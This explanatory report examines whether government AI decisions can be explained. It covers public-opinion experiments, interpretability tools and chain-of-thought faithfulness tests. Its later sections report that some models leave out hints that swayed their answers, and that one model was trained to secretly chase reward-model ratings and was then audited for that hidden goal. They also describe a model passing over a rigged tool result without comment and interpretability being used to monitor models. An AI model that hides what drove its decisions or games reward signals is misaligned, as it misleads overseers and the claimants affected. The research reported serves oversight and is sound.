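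The outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought the AI fair, trusted it, accepted its decisions and would use it. The analysis gave evidence against an overall effect of transparency, rather than merely failing to find one. But the effect of transparency depended on whether the task seemed more suited to a machine or a human, so it may help in some cases and do nothing or even harm in others.

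Both of Grimmelikhuijsen's cases involved bad news for the person concerned, while Esch and colleagues also included good news. People who get what they want have less reason to care how the decision was made. Esch and colleagues expected transparency to matter more after a bad outcome, but the interactions they emphasise involve the type of task. The two experiments also presented transparency differently, and a clear reason for a refusal differs from "high" transparency that overwhelms people with detail.

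### Learning that an AI is opaque

Even if openness earns a government only a little trust, people could lose a lot of trust in it if they discover that a system is opaque. Wuttke and colleagues tested this with 1,198 people in the UK. Participants read three descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Each description was randomly chosen from five versions. In one, officials did the work. In another, an AI did it with clear benefits. In the other three, the AI had the same benefits plus one problem drawn from delegation theory: nobody could understand its decisions (assessability), the government could no longer manage without it (dependency), or people could hardly challenge it (contestability).

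Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. Part of the increase may only reflect the description people were given, because one of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and they had just read that refunds arrived much faster with AI in the tax office.

People felt less in control even when they read only about the benefits of AI. Their average sense of losing control rose from 4.14 with officials to about 4.5 with AI. It reached 5.43 when they also read either that the AI was opaque or that the government depended on it, and 5.36 when they read that its decisions were hard to contest. Each of these problems also reduced trust below the level for officials, despite the benefits. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about one of the problems wanted less AI in government.

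These effects are large, but the descriptions covered much more than opacity. In the tax version, the manufacturer "stubbornly refuses" to disclose the rules, and critics warn that the AI could be too lenient with the wealthy. The text on dependency also mentions decisions that seem "flawed or non-transparent". The effects were about the same size for all three problems, so people may have been reacting to alarming news about AI in general.

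The comparison with officials was uneven as well. The text about human tax officials described them as slow and prone to careless errors, but didn't suggest that nobody could tell how they reached their decisions or that they might favour the wealthy. Because the descriptions raised these concerns only about the AI, the experiment can't show whether people would mind opacity less in an official. It also had no version in which the AI was unusually open, so it measured the damage from opacity but not any benefit from extra transparency.

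#### Experience and information

Experience of AI's decisions might change people's views more than information about AI does. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and surveyed them three times. Either an algorithm or a member of staff assigned each worker to a well-paid task or a less attractive one. Both tasks involved the same work, which was rating comments. Some workers rated mostly positive comments about AI, some rated mostly negative ones, and others rated comments about fashion. A few days later, 1,502 of them completed the last survey, which appeared to come from an unrelated employer and asked about using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions.

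Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on public policy, whether it gave them the better task or the worse one. They had noticed the algorithm, because those it assigned to tasks were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they apparently didn't connect the experience with government.

People who had rated positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Negative comments lowered support by 8 points. Even workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading positive comments. But views on using AI in parole decisions, where support had been among the lowest to begin with, hardly changed.

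When asked which positive comment was most persuasive, 26% of workers picked the one about AI's accuracy, more than any other. Workers who had read negative comments most often chose the ones about racial discrimination (25.5%) and using data about groups to judge individuals (23%). These answers are much like those in the Verasight poll, where lack of bias and accuracy came first.

The experiment didn't test transparency directly, but it suggests that what a government tells people about its AI could affect support more than their own encounters with it. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, and just 15% of the workers were familiar with it. People who have since used chatbots for years may have firmer views.

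### What people want published

People may give transparency little weight in these choices because they don't expect to use the information themselves. That attitude was common among participants in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The study recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds, 32 of whom completed about a month of online tasks and group discussions. They considered algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and helped design notices about them. The sample is far too small for meaningful percentages, but the participants had time to think about a subject that almost none of them had considered before.

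They wanted the government to make every category of information about its algorithms available somewhere, most likely on a website, but expected to look only if something went wrong. They expected journalists and researchers to examine the material for them and raise any concerns. One woman over 65 said she "would not be particularly interested" in how a given algorithm worked, but still wanted the fullest information to be available, especially for people who felt unfairly treated.

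On this view, transparency is rather like insurance, which helps reconcile the surveys with the choice experiments. People can sincerely want the information to exist and still prefer the more accurate algorithm, because mistakes are easier to imagine than the day they will need the records. Their choices before a decision could therefore understate how much they will want an explanation after a refusal.

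Participants settled on two levels of information. They thought anyone affected by an algorithm should be told, without having to ask, what it does, why the office is using it, and how to find out more or raise a question. Everything else could go on a website, including the data, the risks, the extent of human oversight, and the technical details, which they ranked last. They cared most about getting the first level of information in advance when a bad outcome was likely or would be serious.

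They also assumed that the public sector couldn't afford the best technology and would get inaccurate algorithms, so they wanted reassurance that the systems worked. BritainThinks concluded that publishing information, for example in a public register of algorithms, would probably do little for trust on its own because few people would know to look for it. Signs, letters and local announcements would reach more people.

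## What can be read from inside an AI system

Participants in the BritainThinks study expected journalists and researchers to examine the technical details for them. How much those experts could find out depends on the system. It would differ, for example, between a small points table and a language model handling the same claim.

### A claim scored by hand

As an invented example, suppose a council pays a hardship grant to any household that scores at least 6 points under four rules:

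| Rule | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Income is below £1,200 a month | 3 |
| A child under five lives in the home | 2 |
| A health condition prevents an adult in the home from working | 3 |
| Savings are above £3,000 | −4 |

A claimant has an income of £1,100 a month, a three-year-old and £400 in savings. The claimant also has a bad back but still works a few shifts, so the official who fills in the form records that no health condition prevents work. The score is 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5, and the council refuses the claim.

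The claimant can see that the bad back is worth arguing about, since winning that point would add 3 and bring the score to 8, and that the savings rule made no difference.

An outsider could check the whole scheme by hand, because four yes-or-no rules allow only 16 combinations. Working through them shows that a household qualifies only if it has a low income, a health condition that prevents work, and savings of no more than £3,000. The rule about young children never changes the result. The council probably didn't intend that, and an outsider could have pointed it out before the first claim arrived.

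### The same claim in a language model

Now suppose the council gives a language model the four rules, the claimant's form and a letter from the claimant's doctor, and tells it to answer "grant" or "refuse". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through dozens of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers process the information at each token using units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the last token into a probability for every token it could write next. If "refuse" has by far the highest probability, the model will almost certainly write it.

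A person can read the four rules in the input, but not once the text has been converted into numbers, and no later step has to correspond to "add 3 points for low income". The numbers at "£1,100" soon combine information from the income rule and from anything else earlier in the file that training has made relevant. The model may do something equivalent to adding up the points, or it may respond to a doubtful tone in the doctor's letter. Either could produce "refuse", and no line in the record shows a total of 5.

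The record would also be enormous. A large model could plausibly have 60 layers and compute 8,000 numbers per token at each layer. For a file of 4,000 tokens, that comes to about 1.9 billion intermediate numbers before the model writes a word. A person reading one per second without a break would need about 60 years. A computer could search them much faster, so the bigger obstacle is that a single number rarely means anything by itself.

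Lindsey and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. For example, two neurons could represent "young child" as the pattern (1, 0), "illness" as (0, 1) and "savings" as (0.7, 0.7). A value of 0.7 on the first neuron could then come from "savings" or from a weak trace of "young child". Looking at both neurons doesn't settle it, because weak traces of "young child" and "illness" together would also produce (0.7, 0.7).

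The model's weights are no easier to read as a list of instructions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that are irrelevant to a model's behaviour or even harm it. Researchers think these connections arise because a model has to represent many concepts with too few numbers. Two concepts that never occur together in real text can still have a strong connection, which a reader could easily mistake for a rule. A strong connection between "twins" and "refuse" in the council's model could be a real prejudice or an accident that never affects a claim.

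With full access to the model, the council can run the same file again without the doctor's letter and see whether the answer changes, which it could never do with a caseworker. This test can show that the letter mattered, but not how the model used it, and someone has to think of testing the letter.

### Breaking the numbers into features

Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal activity how it reaches its outputs. One common approach, sparse dictionary learning, describes that activity with a large set of units called features, in the hope that each will stand for a single concept. It takes in activations, the numbers that a model computes while processing text, and learns to rebuild each activation from a few features:

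activation ≈ s₁ × feature₁ + s₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each s is the strength of a feature, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. This resolves the ambiguity in the two-neuron example. The method would describe (0.7, 0.7) as one unit of "savings" because the alternative needs two features to produce the same numbers.

Researchers look at passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas". They can test the label by turning the feature up or down inside the model and checking that the output changes in a way that fits. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. For each token, their method lists the active features and their strengths.

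The labels are rough, however. For example, one of the features labeled "Texas" responds specifically to law and government in Texas. Some concepts have no feature at all, and anything the features miss goes into the error term, which nobody can interpret.

Access to features did not reliably help an AI agent find a secret planted in a model, in a test that resembled a real investigation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had the agent investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believed would earn high ratings from reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal this. The agent found a feature for putting chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea that connected these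 habits.

### Tracing the steps

Attribution graphs are meant to show how one active concept led to another, which a list of active concepts can't show. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

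To find out, the researchers built a replacement model that used features in place of neurons. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to account for the remaining differences. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected other features and the final answer, deleted the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. This left a diagram of boxes and arrows that a person could follow.

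In the diagram, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". Both routes promoted "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model seemed to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at once.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity inside the original one:

| Change inside Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result |
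| --- | --- |
| Turn down "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Turn down "say a capital" | The model no longer answered with a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California.

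A graph like this would be very useful to the claimant with the bad back. It might show "works some shifts" activating "able to work", which promoted "refuse", so the claimant would know what to dispute. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needed an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Each graph also explains only one output token, which might be enough for "refuse" but not for a decision letter with hundreds of tokens.

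Because the method copies the attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the model drew on one part of the text instead of another. In a long case file, that could be the most important thing to explain. A graph could show that the sentence about shifts contributed to the refusal without showing why the doctor's warning in the next sentence did not affect the decision.

The replacement model can also reach the right answer through steps the original model didn't take. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the kind of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used, demonstrates this in a toy system with known workings. The method can turn a chain of several steps into direct connections, and the pressure to use few features can encourage this. The post also offers preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language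 models. Suppose a model guessed a claimant's ethnicity from an address and refused the claim because of it. A graph that showed "address" leading straight to "refuse" would leave out the worst part of the decision, the use of ethnicity.

Even an accurate graph may not give a single reason for an answer, because Lindsey and colleagues found several routes contributing to the output on almost every prompt. When they asked the model with the planted secret for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The route through features about reward models' preferences was weaker than others, but suppressing those features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". An explanation that listed only the strongest influences could therefore omit one that the answer depended on, which makes it harder to say what a faithful explanation of a refused claim would have to include.

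Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions of Anthropic's method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the research group EleutherAI. But Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe, because it could easily miss the computation that matters. For the same reason, an auditor who found no sign of prejudice in a graph could not be sure that the model was unprejudiced.

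### Translating activity into text

Features and graphs need a specialist to interpret them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that produces sentences instead. One copy of the model describes the activation at one token in one layer, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in an activation if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

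Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by comparing the error with what they would get by guessing the average activation every time:

share of variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of the average guess)

If guessing the average activation gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt activation had an error of 3, the share of variation recovered would be 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The actual tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variation. These scores don't measure how much of a decision the tools explain, because the tools cover a single layer and the lost part could be trivial or could include the fact that decided the case.

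A description can score well without being true, or even readable. In some early attempts, the text became garbled while the score kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training the tool on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the researchers prompted Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like when writing these summaries. The descriptions' resemblance to an inner monologue is therefore partly a matter of style, and is weak evidence that the model thinks that way.

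#### Editing the description

Better evidence comes from changing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about somebody grabbing a carrot. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit before the model began that line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

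This might only show that adding "mouse" to a model makes it write about mice. To avoid that problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked for a random odd number but included a line of code showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the description, changing only "reward" to "penalty", and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice of number.

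#### Discoveries and false statements

The tool has helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. Its descriptions suggested that, well before replying, the model had concluded from faint cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. A model that handled benefit claims could make a similar guess about a claimant and not mention it in its letter.

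But the descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur across nearby tokens. These statements were about the text, so they could be checked against it. A claimant would need statements about what the model was "thinking", and there is no such check for those.

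For that reason, the researchers use the tool's descriptions to form hypotheses and then test them in other ways. In one case, they had Opus 4.6 do a sum with a separate tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Another reader might have accused it of lying, so the descriptions still require expert judgment, even though they are in English.

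Finding no problem is also weak evidence that none exists. To check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the researchers read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, they found less suspicion this way than the model had expressed in writing. The sample had mostly missed the relevant passage, and descriptions of the tokens right next to it didn't reveal the suspicion either.

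The tool did better than features at finding the planted secret. Agents using it could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably observed with earlier tools. According to Dubach, the success rate was 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the alternatives. At least 85% of the investigations still failed, even though the researchers knew there was something to find. The result also depended on which layer of the model the tool was trained on. A version trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the secret behind them.

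#### Asking direct questions

An activation oracle is a related tool that answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents the user as ill. A claimant's lawyer would probably prefer specific answers to a general description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on tests of detecting hidden behaviour.

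The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction, and that the oracles confidently made things up. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce made-up and vague answers with better training, but improved the oracles' abilities only marginally. They also note that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the original text from the activation. It could then answer from the text, much as an outsider would, without detecting anything about how the model used it.

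*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence some oracles express in writing doesn't reflect the uncertainty in their own activations. An appeal panel could therefore receive a wrong answer with no warning that it was doubtful.

### Where the research stood at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and was finding it more practical to translate the model's activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable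 enough to be a primary line of defence.

One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, people who check them will depend more on tools that examine activations.

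Another reason is that developers need to investigate incidents in which models misbehave. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which factors drove its decision. A refused claimant wants to know much the same thing. But no benefits office could devote a team of specialists to each of thousands of refusals, as a developer can to a serious incident.

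Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Two leading laboratories have thus scaled back the kind of research most likely to produce a full explanation of a decision.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they dispute the view that neurons are too tangled to study directly. They find that neurons are mostly inactive, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will fire. If this holds up widely, researchers may not need to replace neurons with features, which introduces errors. They would still have to work out how a great many neurons combined to produce "refuse".

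There may also be less to read than the full record suggests. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona searched for the part of a model that best reproduces its full output (*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, 2026). A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to recover the most likely next tokens. For a one-word decision, this could greatly reduce how much of the model needs to be examined, although the numbers in that part would still need interpreting.

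Anthropic's researchers are also improving ways to identify the concepts in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method that estimates how small changes in an activation affect what the model later writes, and uses those estimates to list the concepts the activation represents. Their new version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example. They ask readers to treat it as an early result.

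### Choosing a model that people can read

Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by using simpler models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards to an unreadable model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, a government could use the explanation instead.

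Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of previous offences, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. One simple model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use and whose formula is secret.

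A more general reason to expect such models to exist is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and when there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. Finding a simple one can take considerable effort and expertise, and a company may earn more by selling a secret formula. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model if a readable one performs as well.

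This seems right for a decision like the hardship grant, where the council has already written the rules, though it wouldn't guarantee that the rules are good. The arrest model counts being a young man against a person, which many people would consider unfair, but at least they can see that it does.

The case is weaker when the facts are not yet in a table. A points table or three rules about age and previous offences can't be applied to a doctor's letter until somebody or something has turned "manages occasional shifts with considerable pain" into a yes or a no. Language models can do this kind of work, translate a claimant's letter, or find the relevant page in a long medical file far better than any simple readable model can.

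The council could combine a language model with the points table. The model would answer only the question about health and work and quote a sentence to support its answer. An official would confirm or correct the answer, and the council would use the points table for the rest of the decision. Everyone could then see which part of the decision came from the model. In the example, though, that answer makes the difference between 5 points and 8, and the table wouldn't show why the model gave it, just as it doesn't show why a caseworker chose a particular descriptor. The quoted sentence would give the claimant something to challenge, even if it had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

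## Whether a model's explanation matches what drove its answer

A council that can't interpret a language model's internal activity can still ask the model for its reasons. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, which people can read without special tools. But it is hard to tell whether either kind of text is faithful to what produced the answer. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and different tests can give different results.

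### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers add something to the input that ought not to matter, and check whether the model mentions it when it changes the answer. As an invented example, suppose a council gives a model 200 benefit files and the model grants 120 of the claims. The council then runs the same files again with one extra line, which states that a senior colleague thinks the claim should fail. This time the model refuses 40 of the 120 claims it had granted. The council reads the reasoning in those 40 cases and finds that 10 of them acknowledge the colleague's opinion:

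faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer = 10/40 = 25%

The rate leaves out the other 160 files because the hint didn't change the result in them, so it doesn't measure how easily the hint sways the model. If the colleague's hint had changed the result in only four files, and the model's explanation had disclosed this in one of them, the rate would also be 25%.

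Some of the 40 switches could be unrelated to the colleague, since a model may change its answer after any small change in wording. If 5 of them were unrelated, and the reasoning in those cases did not mention the colleague, they should not count as failures to disclose an influence. The fairer rate would then be 10/35, or about 29%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Richard J. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompt, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning didn't mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases where models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though it had demonstrably affected their answer.

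In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain why the hint was left out.

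Reasoning models still seem to acknowledge what influenced their answers more often than earlier models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

### Results from twelve newer and older models

Young ran a much larger test in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Hints added as text changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, about a third of the attempts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The kind of hint made a large difference:

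| What the added text told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- |
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

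Models were least likely to disclose social pressure and most likely to disclose apparent rule-breaking. This is unfortunate for a benefits office, where a colleague's opinion or an earlier refusal in the file is more likely to influence a decision than an improperly obtained answer.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's test, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and notes that the model may have changed. Young also scored the answers with a method that started with a keyword search, which put acknowledgment of the professor's opinion at 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9%. Presumably the models often mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as the result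 of their own working.

The hints may also make models appear to disclose more than they would in ordinary use. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A caseworker's note would usually look helpful, so a model might follow it without mentioning it.

Larger models were not noticeably more faithful. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was the most faithful, at 89.9%, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash was the least, at 39.7%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came second, at 84.9%, although it uses far fewer weights for each token than the DeepSeek model.

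#### What reaches the final answer

A claimant would normally receive the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young searched both the answer and the reasoning for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "grader". This measures only whether the text mentioned the hint, not whether it gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned it in its final answer |
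| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Young suggests the models suppress what they have recognised. But they may just have been brief, because the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to list their influences. Either way, two of the models whose reasoning was most faithful gave almost no sign of the hint in the part a claimant would see. A council that wanted to disclose such influences would have to keep the reasoning and release it with the letter.

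A model's full reasoning may not be available to release, because most of the newest commercial models show their users only a summary of it. Outsiders who test these models therefore can't tell whether the model failed to mention a hint or the summary left it out.

### Explanations without a planted hint

Hint tests show that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer, but real files don't usually contain a planted answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies that arise without one, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and making up a different argument for each. Rates were as high as 13% for one production model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These rates are far lower than the failure rates in hint tests, but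 the two measures aren't comparable. Hint tests count only cases in which the hint swayed the model, while this paper counted contradictions across all the questions, most of which may not have been likely to produce a made-up argument.

Some researchers test for more ordinary influences by changing one fact about a person. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender, but they mentioned age in 62% of the original answers and 72% of the answers after the swap, and traits or skills in more than 80% of both.

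To measure such mismatches, Matton and colleagues calculate how much each fact changes the model's answers. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

effect = sum over the possible answers of: new share × ln(new share / old share)

In the nursing example, the swap raised the older applicant's share from 0.26 to 0.70 and lowered the younger applicant's from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If the swap had not changed the shares, the effect would be 0. When a fact has several possible alternatives, its effect is the average over all of them.

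The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each fact as an influence. A score of 1 would mean the citations rise exactly in line with the effects, and a negative score would mean the explanations tend to cite the facts that matter less.

| Model | Questions prone to social bias | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
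| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had the highest scores, but the ranking may be due to chance because each score comes from only 30 questions. Claude's medical score, for example, could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.59.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing treatment. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had much less effect. A disability assessor relying on those explanations would have checked her blood pressure and pulse instead of her mental state.

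A model's explanation can also omit a desirable influence. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man and a low-income man, was "generally incompetent". It nearly always declined to choose, citing the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Developers train models to avoid answers that could be prejudiced, and Matton and colleagues think this training influenced the refusals without appearing in the explanations.

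#### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and changed the names and pronouns to signal race or gender. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept the models almost unbiased. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points even though the models were still told not to discriminate. The differences always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

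The models' reasoning didn't show that race or gender had influenced their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it was 10 to 11 percentage points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. They found 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged either factor. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, because a model can give different answers about the same borderline candidate. But chance would change as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so it can't explain the overall difference in interview rates.

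Looking inside the models worked better than reading their reasoning. In four models with public weights, the researchers found the patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender and moved them to a neutral midpoint. This typically reduced the bias to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. So a government might be able to remove a known influence from a model even if it could not fully explain any decision.

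#### Searching for influences that nobody has suggested

Karvonen and Marks knew what to look for, but a claimant may not know which irrelevant fact mattered. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such facts. One language model reads a few files and proposes facts that might matter. Another program writes versions of many files with and without each fact, and the researchers compare the decisions. They count a fact as an unmentioned influence if it significantly shifts the decisions and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flips.

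They tested seven models on hiring, loan applications and university admissions. Most of the influences shifted approval rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, and those involving gender or race again favoured women and minorities. Some influences involved neither. For example, two of Google's Gemma models had loan approval rates 3.3 to 4.8 points higher when the applicant wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. A benefits claimant who writes clumsily would have good reason to want to know about such an influence.

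Two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion show how a model's explanation can change to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation would look reasonable by itself. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 points more often, and it mentioned religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

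A small average effect doesn't show which applicants were affected. For most applicants, changing the religion would not have changed the decision. To find out whether it mattered for a particular applicant, somebody would have to rerun that person's file, preferably several times, with only the sentence about religion changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that changing one fact can accidentally change others, and that an unmentioned influence can be legitimate. The search also misses some influences, finding 85% of the biases they had instructed a model to apply secretly. These studies mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025, so a council would need to test whatever model it planned to use.

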